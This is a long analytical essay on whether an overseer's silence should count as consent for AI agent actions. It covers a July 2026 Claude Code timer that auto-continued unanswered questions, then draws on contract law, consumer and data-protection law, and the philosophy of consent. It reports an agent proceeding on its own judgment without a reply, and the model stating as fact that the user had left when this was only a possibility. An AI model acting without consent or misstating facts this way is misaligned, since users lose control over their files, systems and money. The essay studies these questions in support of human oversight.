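# Why silence should not count as consent for AI actions

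## How an AI agent comes to treat silence as consent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or spending money. Sometimes it asks a question of its overseer, the person who can approve, correct or stop it, and gets no reply. Developers decide in advance what happens then by setting a timeout rule, which specifies how long a request can go unanswered and whether the agent then proceeds, cancels or keeps waiting. If the rule is to proceed, the overseer's silence has the same practical effect as a yes. People have long disputed whether silence should ever have that effect in contract law, medicine, the philosophy of consent and the law of agency, which governs people and companies that act for others.

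### The sixty-second timer

In July 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, began treating silence as permission to proceed, without warning its users. Its AskUserQuestion tool lets the model pause in the middle of a task and offer the user a choice between a few options. The program used to wait indefinitely for the answer. In version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on 1 July, the tool stopped waiting after 60 seconds without activity and sent the model an automatic message instead. The message noted that the user might be away from the keyboard and instructed the model to proceed on its best judgment. In *Claude Code*, the developer Olaf Alders (2026) reproduces the on-screen text from one of his own sessions. Below a notice that nobody had responded for 60 seconds, the model wrote, "The user stepped away. I'll proceed with best judgment." The model stated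 the user's absence as a fact, although the automatic message had mentioned it only as a possibility.

Users had little chance to notice the timer. The dialog looked like any other question for the first 40 seconds, and a countdown appeared only in the last 20, according to *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, a summary of Alders's analysis on nocode.tech, a site that promotes rival kinds of software. If a user answered part of a longer question and then paused, the timer submitted the partial answer and the model had to guess the rest. The timer did not apply to permission prompts, the separate dialogs in which Claude Code asks permission to run a particular command. But some teams turn those prompts off or approve whole classes of commands in advance, and for them the question was the last point at which a person could step in.

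Anthropic's changelog did not mention the timer. Early on 2 July a user named Aleksey Nogin reported it in the project's public tracker on GitHub, as issue 73125, and within the hour another user had posted the name of an undocumented variable that controlled the delay. Version 2.1.199 came out the same day, and none of the 24 entries in its changelog mentioned the timer. Version 2.1.200 reversed the behaviour on 3 July. By then the issue had drawn many complaints, and Alders counted 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments on it. He had asked Claude Code to compile this chronology, and he advised readers to check anything they meant to rely on. Two other records support its main points. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), an outside log of releases, lists new variables for away-from-keyboard countdowns and timeouts in that version. Anthropic's note on 2.1.200 says that questions would "no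 longer auto-continue by default" and that users could opt into an idle timeout.

The timer still exists, but a person now has to turn it on. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, lists the choices as 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or never, with "never" as the default. When the time runs out, the program takes whichever option is selected in the dialog. The setting works only in a user's personal settings file, so a team cannot impose it through a shared project.

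After Alders published his analysis, the engineer responsible for the change, Thariq, who had built and maintained AskUserQuestion, responded on the discussion site Hacker News. He wrote that people were using more powerful models in new ways, and that he had heard many complaints about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He said feedback on the timer inside the company had been good, but he apologised and said the change should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog. He also wrote that he "did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", though he now saw that some users relied on it as one.

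Thariq's critics agreed that the problem he set out to solve was real. Alders replied that he too had left a job he expected to run for hours, then returned to find a question it had asked in the first few minutes. Another user in the thread defended the timer even as a default, arguing that a question is not a permission prompt, that the models are good enough to pick an option, and that the person can correct the result afterwards. That argument is fair for the layout of a web page but weak for a remote server or a live database, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. A commenter who otherwise liked the feature wanted deletions and changes to outside systems to wait for a human every time.

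Thariq's remark about the safety gate raises the harder question of what an agent's questions are for. One participant in the thread with Thariq thought the tool was asking for authorisation, missing information and preferences, and that a single timeout policy could not suit all three. Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes requests for permission, such as permission to delete files, from clarifying questions, such as which database a new project should use. Real questions can be both. For example, an agent might ask "staging or production?", where staging is a rehearsal copy of a service and production is the version that customers use. This is phrased as a clarifying question, but if the agent guesses "production", it changes a live system without anyone's permission. The effect on the user is the same even though the engineer meant the tool for preferences.

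Developers can also keep a job from stalling without choosing "proceed". In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) added a setting that makes Claude Code deny any command that would otherwise wait on a permission prompt, and then continue its turn. This helps less with clarifying questions, since an agent that does not know which database to use may have no other work to do.

### Why a person may not answer

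When the 60 seconds ran out, the program had registered only that nobody had responded, which can happen in at least five different situations.

- The person agrees. She has read the question, is content with the option at the top, and sees no need to say so.
- The person objects but is slow. She is composing a correction, or checking with a colleague before she sends one. Some of the people whose half-finished answers the timer submitted may have been in this position.
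- The person is undecided. One user in the thread with Thariq had turned to a second monitor to look something up in the product documentation, precisely in order to answer, and turned back to find the question gone. The programmer who wrote *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) was still weighing which approach to take when the agent chose one and set to work. It happened three times before he looked for the cause.
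- The person never saw the request. Another user was reading the text above the question and had not yet reached it. Alders pointed out that someone who runs several agents may get questions from two of them within the same minute.
- The person can no longer answer. She is asleep, or on a flight, or has lost access to the account, or has fallen ill or died.

The person agrees in only one of these five cases. In another, she objects but has not said so. If she is undecided, an agent that guesses her answer is making the decision for her, even if it guesses well. If she never saw the request, her silence is not a response to it.

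A longer timer sorts some of these cases and leaves others as they were. Ten minutes in place of one would have rescued the user at the second monitor and probably most of those who were typing an objection. It would have done nothing for the user who starts a job on the way to bed, whose silence at ten minutes is the same as at one. (How probable each cause is after a given wait is a separate matter, which depends on the person and the setting.)

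### What consent does, and four things that resemble one another

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. A neighbour who drives your car with your consent is borrowing it, but without your consent he wrongs you, even if he returns it clean and with a full tank. Similarly, an agent's user has the right to control her files, accounts, money and name, and her consent removes the complaint she would otherwise have against whoever used them. Her consent covers only what she agreed to, and it doesn't remove other people's complaints. If she lets an agent write to her customers, they may still object to what they receive.

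An agent can choose well and still act without consent. People who defend the timer by pointing to the quality of the model's choices therefore don't address the complaint that many users made. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* objects that its author "never chose anything", not that the agent chose badly.

Express consent is permission that a person gives in words or by an act meant to convey it, such as holding out a glass when a host offers more wine. An act done for another reason is not express consent, even if a program records it as a choice. Several people in the thread with Thariq complained that Claude Code had taken a mouse click as an answer when they had clicked only to bring the window to the front.

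Tacit consent is also real consent, but a person gives it by staying silent when they know others will take that as a yes. Suppose some friends have agreed that whoever cooks on Friday will expect everyone for dinner unless they decline by noon. Anna reads the reminder, wants to come, and doesn't reply, so she has accepted the invitation. If her phone had been off all week, she would not have accepted, although the cook would have seen the same silence.

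Presumed consent is consent that others attribute to a person who has given no permission, on the grounds that she would agree if they could ask her or that she has not opted out. A neighbour who sees water running from under your door while you are abroad and breaks a window pane to reach the tap is relying on the first ground. The second depends on an opt-out default, a rule that counts people as agreeing until they object.

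Implied authority is permission that an earlier instruction reasonably includes without stating it. If you ask a friend to look after your cat for two weeks and leave her some money, she can buy more cat food when it runs out without asking you again. If she did message you about it and got no reply, her authority would still come from your original request, not from your silence.

The timer of 1 July is hard to defend as tacit consent under these definitions. Anthropic had not announced it, and it ran for 40 seconds before a countdown showed, so a user who met it for the first time could not have known that her silence would count as consent. A user who has since set the timeout to five minutes herself is much closer to Anna, at least for the questions she sees. The wording of the automatic message is also evidence against tacit consent, because it gave the user's possible absence as the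 reason to proceed. If she was away, she had not read the question and could not have agreed to anything in it. Anyone who justifies proceeding on that ground has to appeal to what she would have said, or to what she had already asked for when she set the task, and either appeal would need its own defence.

### Five positions and two points of fact

The disagreement over silence divides into five positions, and each would have treated the unanswered question differently.

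The strictest view is that only an expressed yes counts, so an agent without one must wait or leave the act undone, whether the timer runs for a minute or a day. A second view is that silence can count if the parties have agreed on this beforehand. For those who hold it, the fault in version 2.1.198 was that Anthropic made the arrangement alone, and the opt-in setting mostly fixes this. A third view relies on the original instruction: a user who told the agent to finish the job has already authorised the ordinary choices that finishing it requires, so the agent did not need to ask. A fourth is that consent may be presumed in an emergency, when nobody can reach the overseer and waiting would do her serious harm, though a stalled programming job rarely qualifies. The most permissive view is that notice and a chance to object are enough. This is usually put into practice through a veto window,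 a fixed time after notice in which the person can stop the agent before it goes ahead. The 60-second timer was a crude veto window, and users got no notice of it for the first 40 seconds.

Much of the disagreement between these positions is about values, especially how to weigh a person's control over her own affairs against delay. The positions also differ on two factual questions. The first is whether people who say nothing actually agree. If nearly all of them do, an agent that proceeds on silence will seldom act against anyone's wishes, and the case for giving notice and a chance to object becomes much stronger. The second is whether an agent can use the length of the wait, the time of day, and the person's past habits to tell an overseer who is content from one who is asleep. A defender of the strictest view can concede much on both questions, because that view rules out acting on a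 guess that someone would say yes, even if the guess is correct.

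## The view that only an expressed yes counts

On the strictest of the five positions, only express consent counts, so an unanswered question leaves an agent with the same permissions it had before it asked. The position applies only to steps that need the user's consent, such as deleting her files or spending her money, so an agent doesn't have to ask about everything.

Contract lawyers have long followed a similar rule about offers, and the case they usually cite for it concerns a horse.

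### The uncle's letter

In December 1860 Paul Felthouse, a builder in London, talked to his nephew John about buying one of John's horses. Paul thought he had bought it for £30, but John thought he had sold it for 30 guineas (£31 10s). John wrote on 1 January 1861 to point out the mistake, and Paul replied the next day, offering to split the difference at £30 15s. He added, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine".

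John did not answer, but he told William Bindley, the auctioneer who was about to sell his farm stock, that he had already sold this horse. By John's account, Bindley suggested leaving it in the sale anyway and promised to buy it back himself at no charge. On 25 February Bindley forgot and sold the horse to another bidder for £33. He wrote to the uncle on 26 February to apologise, and John wrote the next day, describing the horse as the one he had sold to his uncle.

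Paul sued Bindley for conversion, which means dealing with someone else's property as if one had a right to it. He could win only if the horse was already his on the day of the auction. He won at trial but lost in the Court of Common Pleas in *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). Mr Justice Willes, who gave the main judgment, accepted that John had meant his uncle to have the horse at £30 15s. But John had not told his uncle so or done anything to bind himself, and the uncle "had no right to impose upon the nephew a sale of his horse" just because the nephew had not written back to refuse. A higher court upheld the decision in 1863.

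The judgment is known for its point about silence, but Willes also had another reason for it. A statute required a written note of a sale like this one, and John's letter of 27 February came too late to affect a third party who had dealt with the horse in the meantime. Mr Justice Keating agreed with the result but added that a dispute between the uncle and the nephew would probably have been harder to decide.

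In *Felthouse v Bindley Revisited* (1972), the legal scholar C. Miller argued that the court got the case wrong, because all the evidence showed that the nephew, John, wanted to sell and had acted on that wish when he spoke to Bindley. If contract law exists to give effect to what people agree to, the ruling seems to have defeated that purpose.

Miller is right about what John wanted. But Paul's letter would have been the same if John had found the price insulting or had never received it. If the letter had the force Paul claimed, John would have had to reply just to keep his own horse. The rule protects people's freedom to ignore offers they did not ask for, and it has to cover willing people too, because the sender cannot tell them from the unwilling. It also let John change his mind and sell to someone else at any time before he replied, just as Paul was free to withdraw the offer.

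The ruling did not leave Bindley free to ignore John's spoken instruction, either. Willes pointed out that John himself might have had a claim against the auctioneer for forgetting it.

### The burden of replying, and the ambiguity of silence

Williston, in *The Law of Contracts*, a standard American treatise, gives two reasons for the general rule that silence does not accept an offer. A person who receives an offer has a right to keep silent without being bound by a contract. Silence is also ambiguous, since it "may be due to a variety of causes".

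As agents get better at predicting what their users want, the ambiguity of silence becomes a weaker reason to require an expressed yes, but the burden of replying does not. Suppose a firm writes to 100 people that it will buy their old bicycles for a fair price unless they object, and suppose it knows that 95 of them are delighted. Ambiguity is then a minor problem. But the other five must still write a letter to keep their own bicycles, and the firm has no right to make them do it.

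American contract law also requires more than probable assent when someone has replied to an offer. *Restatement of the Law of Contracts of the American Law Institute* (Williams, 1931) reprints part of the first Restatement, an influential summary of American law, with notes on Missouri cases. Under section 58, an acceptance must be unequivocal, and according to the official comment, a reply that only makes assent a "probable inference" is not enough. In one illustration, a buyer orders goods and the seller replies that the order will receive his attention. This does not create a contract, even though most sellers who write that probably intend to fill the order.

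But Williston also made an argument against the strict position. Suppose the person making an offer says that silence will count as a yes, and the other person stays silent because he means to accept. Williston thought this seemed to meet every requirement for a contract, although he admitted that no court had formally stated the argument. The first Restatement adopted it. In another illustration that Williams reprints, A offers to sell B a horse for $250. B already has the horse in his possession, and A tells him that silence alone will operate as acceptance. If B says nothing, there is a contract only if he intends his silence as acceptance, in which case the horse is his and he owes $250. Under that rule, Paul Felthouse might well have had a good claim against his nephew.

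The illustration helps an AI agent less than it first appears to. Only B knows which kind of silence his was. A court can find out later by hearing him testify and reading his letters, but A has to decide what to do on the day, when both silences look the same to him. An agent whose question has gone unanswered is in A's position, and if it guesses wrong it may have deleted the file before anyone can hold an inquiry. (The Restatement's other exceptions mostly concern people whose earlier dealings, or whose use of what someone offered them, gave their silence a meaning.)

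### Unordered goods, ticked boxes and subscriptions

Legislators have gone further than the judges where one side designs the request and sends it to thousands of people. If a trader posts a set of knives to strangers with a note saying they must pay for it or send it back, anyone who ignores the note has no contract with the trader. But some will pay because they don't know that.

Under Article 27 of the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, consumers don't have to pay for goods they did not order, and their failure to respond does not constitute consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, explains in its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) that mailing unordered merchandise, or a bill for it, is an unfair trade practice in the United States. The American statute also lets the recipient keep the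 goods as a gift. This gives senders a good reason not to guess that a recipient consents. Under the ordinary contract rule, a sender who guesses wrong only fails to make a sale, but under this statute he also loses the goods and may face a penalty.

European data protection law applies the same idea to permission to use personal data. Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32, part of the explanatory preamble, rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes.

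The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a pre-ticked box in *Planet49* (2019, case C-673/17). Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany. Its entry page had a ticked box that let the company store cookies, small files that can track what a person does online, and players who did not want them had to remove the tick. The court held that a player who left the tick in place had not validly consented. In practice nobody could tell whether he had agreed, because he might not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery was not enough either, because it showed only that he agreed to take part in the lottery.

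Claude Code's timer can likewise leave a user with an option the software highlighted for her, though she now has to turn the timer on first. Users of version 2.1.198 had not turned it on, so their position was closer to the lottery player's.

American law on subscriptions is less strict and currently unsettled. The FTC uses "negative option" to mean any sales term that lets a seller treat a customer's silence or failure to act as acceptance of an offer. Examples include magazine subscriptions that renew automatically and free trials that turn into paid plans. The agency's 1973 rule covers only one type, in which a club announces its next selection and ships it to every member who doesn't decline. The rule requires that members have at least ten days to decline. In 2024 the agency's staff estimated that only 25 sellers were subject to it.

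In October 2024 the agency expanded the rule. According to Mondaq's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), the new version would have required sellers to obtain separate affirmative consent to recurring charges and to make cancelling at least as simple as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, because the agency had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires. The agency formally restored the older text in February 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026). In March it asked the public whether it should try again.

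When Mondaq reviewed the position that summer, the agency had announced no replacement or timetable, and about 30 states had laws of their own. The agency has continued to bring individual cases. Crowell & Moring's law-firm digest *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) describes an October lawsuit against Toast, which supplies payment systems to restaurants, for allegedly enrolling customers in extra subscriptions without their consent. In November the agency proposed a settlement with another payments company, Riverside, that would require express informed consent to any charge that depends on a customer's failure to act.

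Congress had already imposed that requirement on internet sellers in the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. According to the FTC's summary, an online seller must disclose the terms and obtain a customer's express informed consent before charging her through a negative option, and it must give her a simple way to stop the charges. Congress set stricter rules for a company that pitches its own product to someone who has just bought from a different website. The company must get the full account number from the customer herself, and she must take an additional step that shows she consents. The first website may not give the company her billing details.

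That higher bar is a useful precedent for AI agents. If the first website could pass on a customer's card number, the second company could charge her without asking her for anything, and Congress required a further act from her in that situation. An AI agent is often in a similar position. Its user may have given it her passwords, her payment card and access to her files for one job, so nothing practical prevents it from using them for another, and the only thing left to check is whether she has said yes.

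Neither the 1973 rule nor the 2010 act goes as far as the strict position, though, because once a customer has expressly agreed to a subscription that renews automatically, her silence is enough to renew it each year.

### Whether a silent yes is consent

A person who silently approves of something is a hard case for the strict position, and philosophers disagree about whether she has consented. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, divides them into two camps. On the mental view, consent is entirely a state of mind. Heidi Hurd has described that state as intending the other person's act to take place, and Larry Alexander as intending to give up any complaint about it. Defenders of this view see words as useful only as evidence of consent that already exists. On the behavioural view, consent requires some outward action.

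Suppose an agent asks a user whether it may delete last year's backups. She reads the question, thinks "fine", and goes to lunch without responding. On the mental view she has consented, so the agent does not wrong her if it deletes the backups. The behavioural view holds that she has not consented, because she never expressed her agreement.

Dougherty defended the behavioural view in an earlier article, *Yes Means Yes* (2015), arguing that consent always requires public behaviour and, when the stakes are high, communication. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016) reconstructs his main argument, which compares consent to a promise. Someone who promises takes on a duty to another person, while someone who consents releases another person from a duty. In Dougherty's example, Paula and Tim agree that he may use her car while she is away and that he will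 water her plants. Everyone agrees that Tim has to communicate his promise. It would be odd if Paula's permission, the other half of the same bargain, could take effect before she had told him anything.

Dougherty then explains why a promise has to be communicated. A promise is useful because both people know about it, and each knows that the other knows. Paula can leave town without asking anyone else to water the plants because she knows that Tim knows he has promised. Philosophers call this common knowledge, and Dougherty argues that consent depends on it too. Tim can take the car without worrying only if he knows that Paula has let him and that she knows it too. Silence is usually too ambiguous to produce this knowledge.

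As Philosophical Disquisitions notes, the argument may prove less than Dougherty wants. It shows that communication is the most reliable way to create common knowledge, but custom can sometimes create it too. If I have fed your cat on every one of your holidays for years, we may both come to assume that I will feed it on the next one, without either of us mentioning it. The blog replies that custom leaves more room for doubt, and that clear communication is necessary when the stakes are high. A defender of the strict position can accept that reply for high-stakes actions such as deleting backups, but it leaves open whether custom is enough for small matters between people who know each other well.

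Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept Dougherty's account of promises but reject his account of consent. The distinction at least seems natural, since a promise gives another person something to count on, so he has to hear about it, whereas a person who consents gives up a complaint of her own, and it is less obvious that she needs anyone else's help to do so. In their example, Jane wants Jim at her pool party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken instead tells Jim that he is not welcome, but Jim comes anyway. Alexander, Hurd and Westen think Jane has no complaint against Jim, although her invitation never reached him. Dougherty replies that the case doesn't count against his view, because Jane did something public when she spoke to Ken, and because a party is a low-stakes matter, for which he does not require communication.

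John Felthouse was in much the same position as Jane. He told Bindley that he had sold the horse, but he did not tell his uncle. A sale is an exchange of promises, though, and both Dougherty and these critics think a promise has to be communicated. They can therefore agree that Paul never bought the horse and still disagree about whether the user who thought "fine" and went to lunch consented. The ruling supports the strict position on AI agents less directly than it seems, because an agent that asks permission is not usually asking for a promise.

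The critics also argued that Dougherty's view makes a man who has sex with a willing but silent partner as culpable as one who has sex with a partner against their will. Dougherty answers that some impermissible acts are much worse than others, as murder is worse than stealing a pear. He describes a shy man and woman who both want to sleep together but are too nervous to say so. On his view, the man acts impermissibly if he goes ahead, because the woman's failure to protest is too ambiguous to be consent, but he does something much less bad than a man who knows that his partner is unwilling.

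That reply makes the strict position sensible in the backups case. If the user is at lunch and privately content with the deletion, an agent that deletes the backups commits a small wrong. The wrong is serious if she was typing "no" at the time. The agent has the same information in both cases, so a developer who sets the timeout rule to "proceed" accepts both wrongs.

The two camps disagree less than their theories suggest about how to act before anyone knows whether a person consents. Alexander and colleagues allow that someone who goes ahead believing there is a significant risk that the other person does not consent acts culpably, even if she does consent. If the user at lunch did consent in her own mind, they could say that nobody wronged her but that whoever chose to proceed on her silence was reckless. The mental view also has a practical difficulty. If a silent yes counts, a silent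 withdrawal should count too. A user who was content at noon may have changed her mind ten minutes later, and no agent can obey a withdrawal that nobody communicates.

The mental and behavioural views still disagree when the evidence of approval is strong. Suppose an agent's records show that a user has agreed to the same deletion on each of the last 50 Fridays. On the mental view, the agent may well be entitled to go ahead the next Friday without a reply, since the only doubt was whether she approved, but on the behavioural view it still has no consent. The full strict position therefore depends on the behavioural view. People who hold the mental view can adopt the same rule as a precaution, but they will have reason to relax it as the evidence improves.

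Whatever consent consists of, another reason to insist on an outward yes is that other people often need to know whether a user agreed. They might be a colleague who shares the database, a manager who has to explain what happened to it, or a court. They can check a recorded yes, but if the record shows only that the agent asked, waited and went ahead, they have to take someone's word for what the user was thinking.

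### How well the rule transfers to AI agents

An agent that asks a question has most of the advantages that made courts and legislators wary of people who make offers. The model writes the question and chooses which options to list, while the developer sets the deadline and benefits when jobs finish without interruption. Paul Felthouse had less control. He wrote the letter and named the price, but John had nearly eight weeks to reply before the auction, compared with 60 seconds for Claude Code's users, and the court still did not treat John's silence as an answer.

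The two cases also differ in who bears the loss. If a court had found that Paul misread his nephew, Paul would have gone without a horse he had never owned. When an agent misreads its user, the user bears the loss. The agent loses nothing, and the developer who wrote the timeout rule may never hear about the mistake.

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that John had not asked for his uncle's letter and owed him no attention, whereas a user has set her agent a task and wants it done. She can expect questions along the way, so she took on some of the burden of replying when she assigned the task. This weakens the complaint that nobody may impose that burden on her.

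This is a good reply to the argument from burden, but it doesn't show that the person who didn't answer has agreed to anything. Suppose a manager ignores an employee's email asking for approval to sign a lease. It is the manager's job to answer, and if the company loses the building, the fault is his, but the employee still isn't allowed to sign. In the same way, someone who neglects a duty to reply to an agent is responsible for the delay and has no right to complain that the job is unfinished when she gets back, but her neglect doesn't give the agent permission to act.

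The strict position is harder to defend when a task is already under way. When an offer lapses, both sides are where they started, but an agent partway through a task may be unable to go back. For example, an agent might have moved half of a shop's customer records to a new server when it finds that some of them clash, and ask the owner, who is asleep, which version to keep. If the agent waits, the shop opens in the morning with its records split between two machines, which could be worse than keeping either version. Under the strict position, the agent should leave the act undone, but this is good advice only when it is safe to do so.

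Asking earlier would solve part of the problem. A well-designed agent would look for clashes before it moved anything, while stopping was still easy, and would keep a copy of both versions so that it never had to choose between them overnight. That would handle many such cases, but some problems appear only halfway through. In those cases, a defender of the strict position has to accept some losses that a good guess would have prevented. She can say that people accept similar losses elsewhere in order to decide about their own property, and that agents allowed to act on good guesses would soon act on any guess they were confident in. I find that persuasive for deletions and payments, but much less so when waiting means a shop cannot open.

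People who hold the strict view also have to guard against a yes that means no more than silence does. The stray clicks that Claude Code took as answers are one example. A user who gets 80 requests in an afternoon may also develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, and her eightieth click is poor evidence that she agreed to anything. A developer who requires a click for every small choice will record many approvals but get very little actual consent, which is a reason to save questions for the steps that need it.

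The strict position clearly rules out a timer like the one of July 2026. Its implications are less clear for a user who has since turned on the timer herself. She expressly agreed that her later silence would count as consent, but she did so before seeing any of the questions, one of which might be about her backups.

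## The view that silence can count by prior arrangement

On the second position, silence can count as consent if the person agreed beforehand that it would. A user who turns on Claude Code's timer herself, for example, has decided in advance what her silence will mean. People who hold this view can accept that Paul Felthouse had no right to decide what his nephew's silence would mean. They add that if the nephew had accepted his uncle's rule, staying silent would have been enough to sell the horse.

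### Four exceptions in American contract law

Section 69 of the second Restatement of Contracts, which the American Law Institute published in 1981, lists the only four cases in which silence counts as acceptance of an offer, and these cases rest on different reasons.

Under one exception, a person who takes the benefit of someone's services must pay for them if she had a reasonable chance to refuse and had reason to know that the worker expected payment. Open Textbooks' *Exceptions* (2016) gives the example of a carpenter who notices a collapsing porch, tells the owner that he is between jobs and can fix it, and starts work while the owner says nothing. The owner owes him his usual fee. NMOneSource's *Acceptance; when silence is acceptance* (1991), a standard instruction for juries in New Mexico, is a little stricter because it requires that the silent person actually knew the other side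 expected payment. Williston notes that courts don't usually infer a promise to pay when the helper is a close relative, especially one in the same household.

Another exception applies when an offer allows a person to accept by silence and she stays silent intending to accept. This is the rule about the horse already in the buyer's possession. Braucher reports in *Offer and Acceptance in the Second Restatement* that Karl Llewellyn, the chief drafter of America's uniform law of sales, objected to the rule. Llewellyn thought it "almost lewd" for a system built on outward signs of agreement to give effect to a hidden intention. The rule stayed in the revision, which Braucher was in charge of at the time.

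Previous dealings can also make silence count as acceptance, if they make it reasonable to expect a person to speak up when she does not want a deal. In an illustration that Williams reprints from the first Restatement, a seller's salesmen have often taken orders from a customer, and the seller has always shipped the goods within a week without sending any notice. If the seller then receives another order and says nothing, and the customer holds off buying elsewhere for a week, the seller must fill the order.

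The last exception concerns people who use goods offered to them. Suppose a man receives a one-volume Shakespeare with a letter asking him either to send $6.50 within a week or to say that he doesn't want it. He owes the $6.50 if he gives the book to his wife without replying, but nothing if he leaves it on a shelf for the sender to collect. The later American statute on unordered merchandise would make a book like this a gift if it came by post. The revised rule also excludes "manifestly unreasonable" terms, so he would not owe $5,000 even if the letter had asked for it.

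Braucher explains that the official comments tie these rules to two older ideas: that people should not enrich themselves unfairly at others' expense, and that they should not let others rely on them and lose by it. Those ideas fit the carpenter, who would lose his labour, and the customer, who would lose a week he could have spent buying elsewhere. But they fit an AI agent badly, because the agent loses nothing by waiting for an answer, and any loss from the delay usually falls on the user. The remaining exception, for intended silence, depends on a state of mind the agent can't see.

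### The eelskins and the barrels of meal

In the best-known case on previous dealings, a supplier named Hobbs sent eelskins to a whip manufacturer in Massachusetts. He had done this four or five times before, and the company had accepted the skins and paid for them. This time it kept them for some months, until they were destroyed, without telling him it did not want them. Hobbs sued for the price.

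In *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co* (1893), the trial judge told the jury that they could find for Hobbs if the company had kept quiet while it had reason to suppose that he thought it was taking his eelskins. The company objected that any stranger could then make a person a buyer by sending him goods. Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, agreed that the instruction might suggest this if it stood alone, but Hobbs was not a stranger to the company. Holmes thought the earlier shipments showed that the company had a standing offer to buy eelskins that were more than 22 inches long and fit for its business. When Hobbs sent such skins, the company had a duty to do something about them, and a jury could treat its long silence as acceptance.

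Holmes relied on the general principle that conduct which signals assent counts as assent "whatever may have been the actual state of mind of the party". The company had to pay whether or not anyone there had wanted the skins, because it could have prevented the loss by sending a short note. A rule like that can fairly decide who pays for a misunderstanding without proof that the silent party agreed to anything, so the ruling is weaker evidence for the second position than it looks.

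The same court soon went further. In *Wheeler v. Klaholt* (1901), a sale of shoes had fallen through, and the sellers asked the buyers either to send payment or to return the goods at once. They heard nothing for more than a month, until a railway company told them the shoes had come back. The court let a jury treat the delay as acceptance, since the parties "were not strangers". Williston thought this took the principle too far, because he could find no reason the buyers had a duty to return the shoes promptly.

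In the Tennessee case of Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet v Holloway, a travelling salesman for a Memphis wholesaler visited a country store on 26 March 1917 and took an order that included 50 barrels of meal. Under the wholesaler's terms, the order did not bind the wholesaler until its Memphis office accepted it, and the shopkeeper could not cancel. The salesman called at the store about once a week after that, but nobody mentioned the order. On 26 May the shopkeeper asked the firm to start delivering the meal, and it told him it had never accepted the order. Prices had risen by about half by then.

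In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, Lansden (1919) held that 60 days was an unreasonable delay and that the wholesaler had accepted the order by its silence. He reasoned that otherwise a seller could hold its customers to their orders while it waited to see whether filling them would be profitable. When the wholesaler asked the court to reconsider, the court added that silence counts against a person only if he had a right and a duty to speak.

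In both Hobbs and Cole-McIntyre, the silent party was a business that regularly dealt through that channel and could easily have answered. The wholesaler had also written the terms and stood to gain by waiting. An AI agent's developer, who sets the deadline for a reply, resembles the wholesaler much more than the user does. If these cases apply to AI at all, they suggest that a company should be bound by its own silence when a customer is waiting for an answer. They give little support for treating a customer's silence as binding.

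### Merchants who know the custom

Sales between businesses in different countries often fall under the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG). UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* reproduces Article 18 of the convention, under which "silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance". The words "in itself" mean that silence can still count by prior arrangement, and Article 9 binds the parties to practices they have established between themselves. Under a similar rule in Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of international commercial law, silence can count as acceptance if a long business relationship, a practice between the parties or a trade usage required the recipient to reject the offer.

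German law has the strongest rule of this kind. Two merchants negotiate a deal, and one then sends the other a letter setting out the terms he thinks they agreed on. If the recipient doesn't object promptly, the letter's terms become the terms of the contract, even where they differ from what the two said. The sender can't rely on the rule if he knowingly misstates what they agreed on, or if the letter departs so far from the negotiations that he had no reason to expect the other merchant to approve.

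This rule on letters of confirmation works because merchants read their business post and know what happens if they ignore such a letter. It does not extend to every message between merchants. In *Insurer v. Shipowner* (2000), a German Maritime Arbitration Association case, one side argued that a shipowner's agent had agreed to change a contract by not reacting to a fax. The arbitrators rejected this because silence is in principle not acceptance, even between merchants.

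Section 362 of the German Commercial Code has a related rule for merchants whose business is to handle other people's affairs. If an existing client asks such a merchant to take on a job, the merchant must reply promptly, and his silence counts as acceptance. The rule places the duty to reply on the professional who acts for others and does not treat the client's silence as agreement.

Users of AI agents have no settled custom to rely on. Claude Code changed what silence meant twice in one week, and someone on holiday could have missed both changes. A custom may develop, as it did among German merchants, but until then the arrangement has to come from something the user herself has said.

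### When the silent party sets the rule

An English tax case is close to the situation of a user who says "if I do not answer by six, send the draft". In July 1991 the managing director of Selectmove, a typesetting company that owed back taxes, met a tax collector named Polland and offered to pay future taxes on time and the arrears at £1,000 a month. According to the director, Polland said he would have to ask his superiors and would get back to him if the proposal was unacceptable. The company heard nothing until October, when the Inland Revenue demanded arrears of £24,650.

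In the Court of Appeal, Gibson (1993), in *Selectmove Ltd, Re*, saw no reason in principle why someone could not accept an offer by silence if he had said that others could take his silence as a yes after a certain time. Such a person, he said, is "undertaking to speak" if he doesn't want the agreement. Gibson noted that the usual rule that silence is not acceptance comes from cases in which the person making the offer tried to impose the deadline. He left the point undecided because the company lost on other grounds. One was that Polland had no authority to accept the proposal for the Revenue, so he could not accept it by silence either.

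Gibson's distinction is the best legal support for the second position. It depends on who sets the rule, and a user who tells her agent what to do at six has set it herself. The company's failed claim is just as relevant to an AI agent that works for a team. A junior employee can't authorise a change to a database he has no power to change by telling the agent to treat his silence as approval.

### Simmons's boardroom

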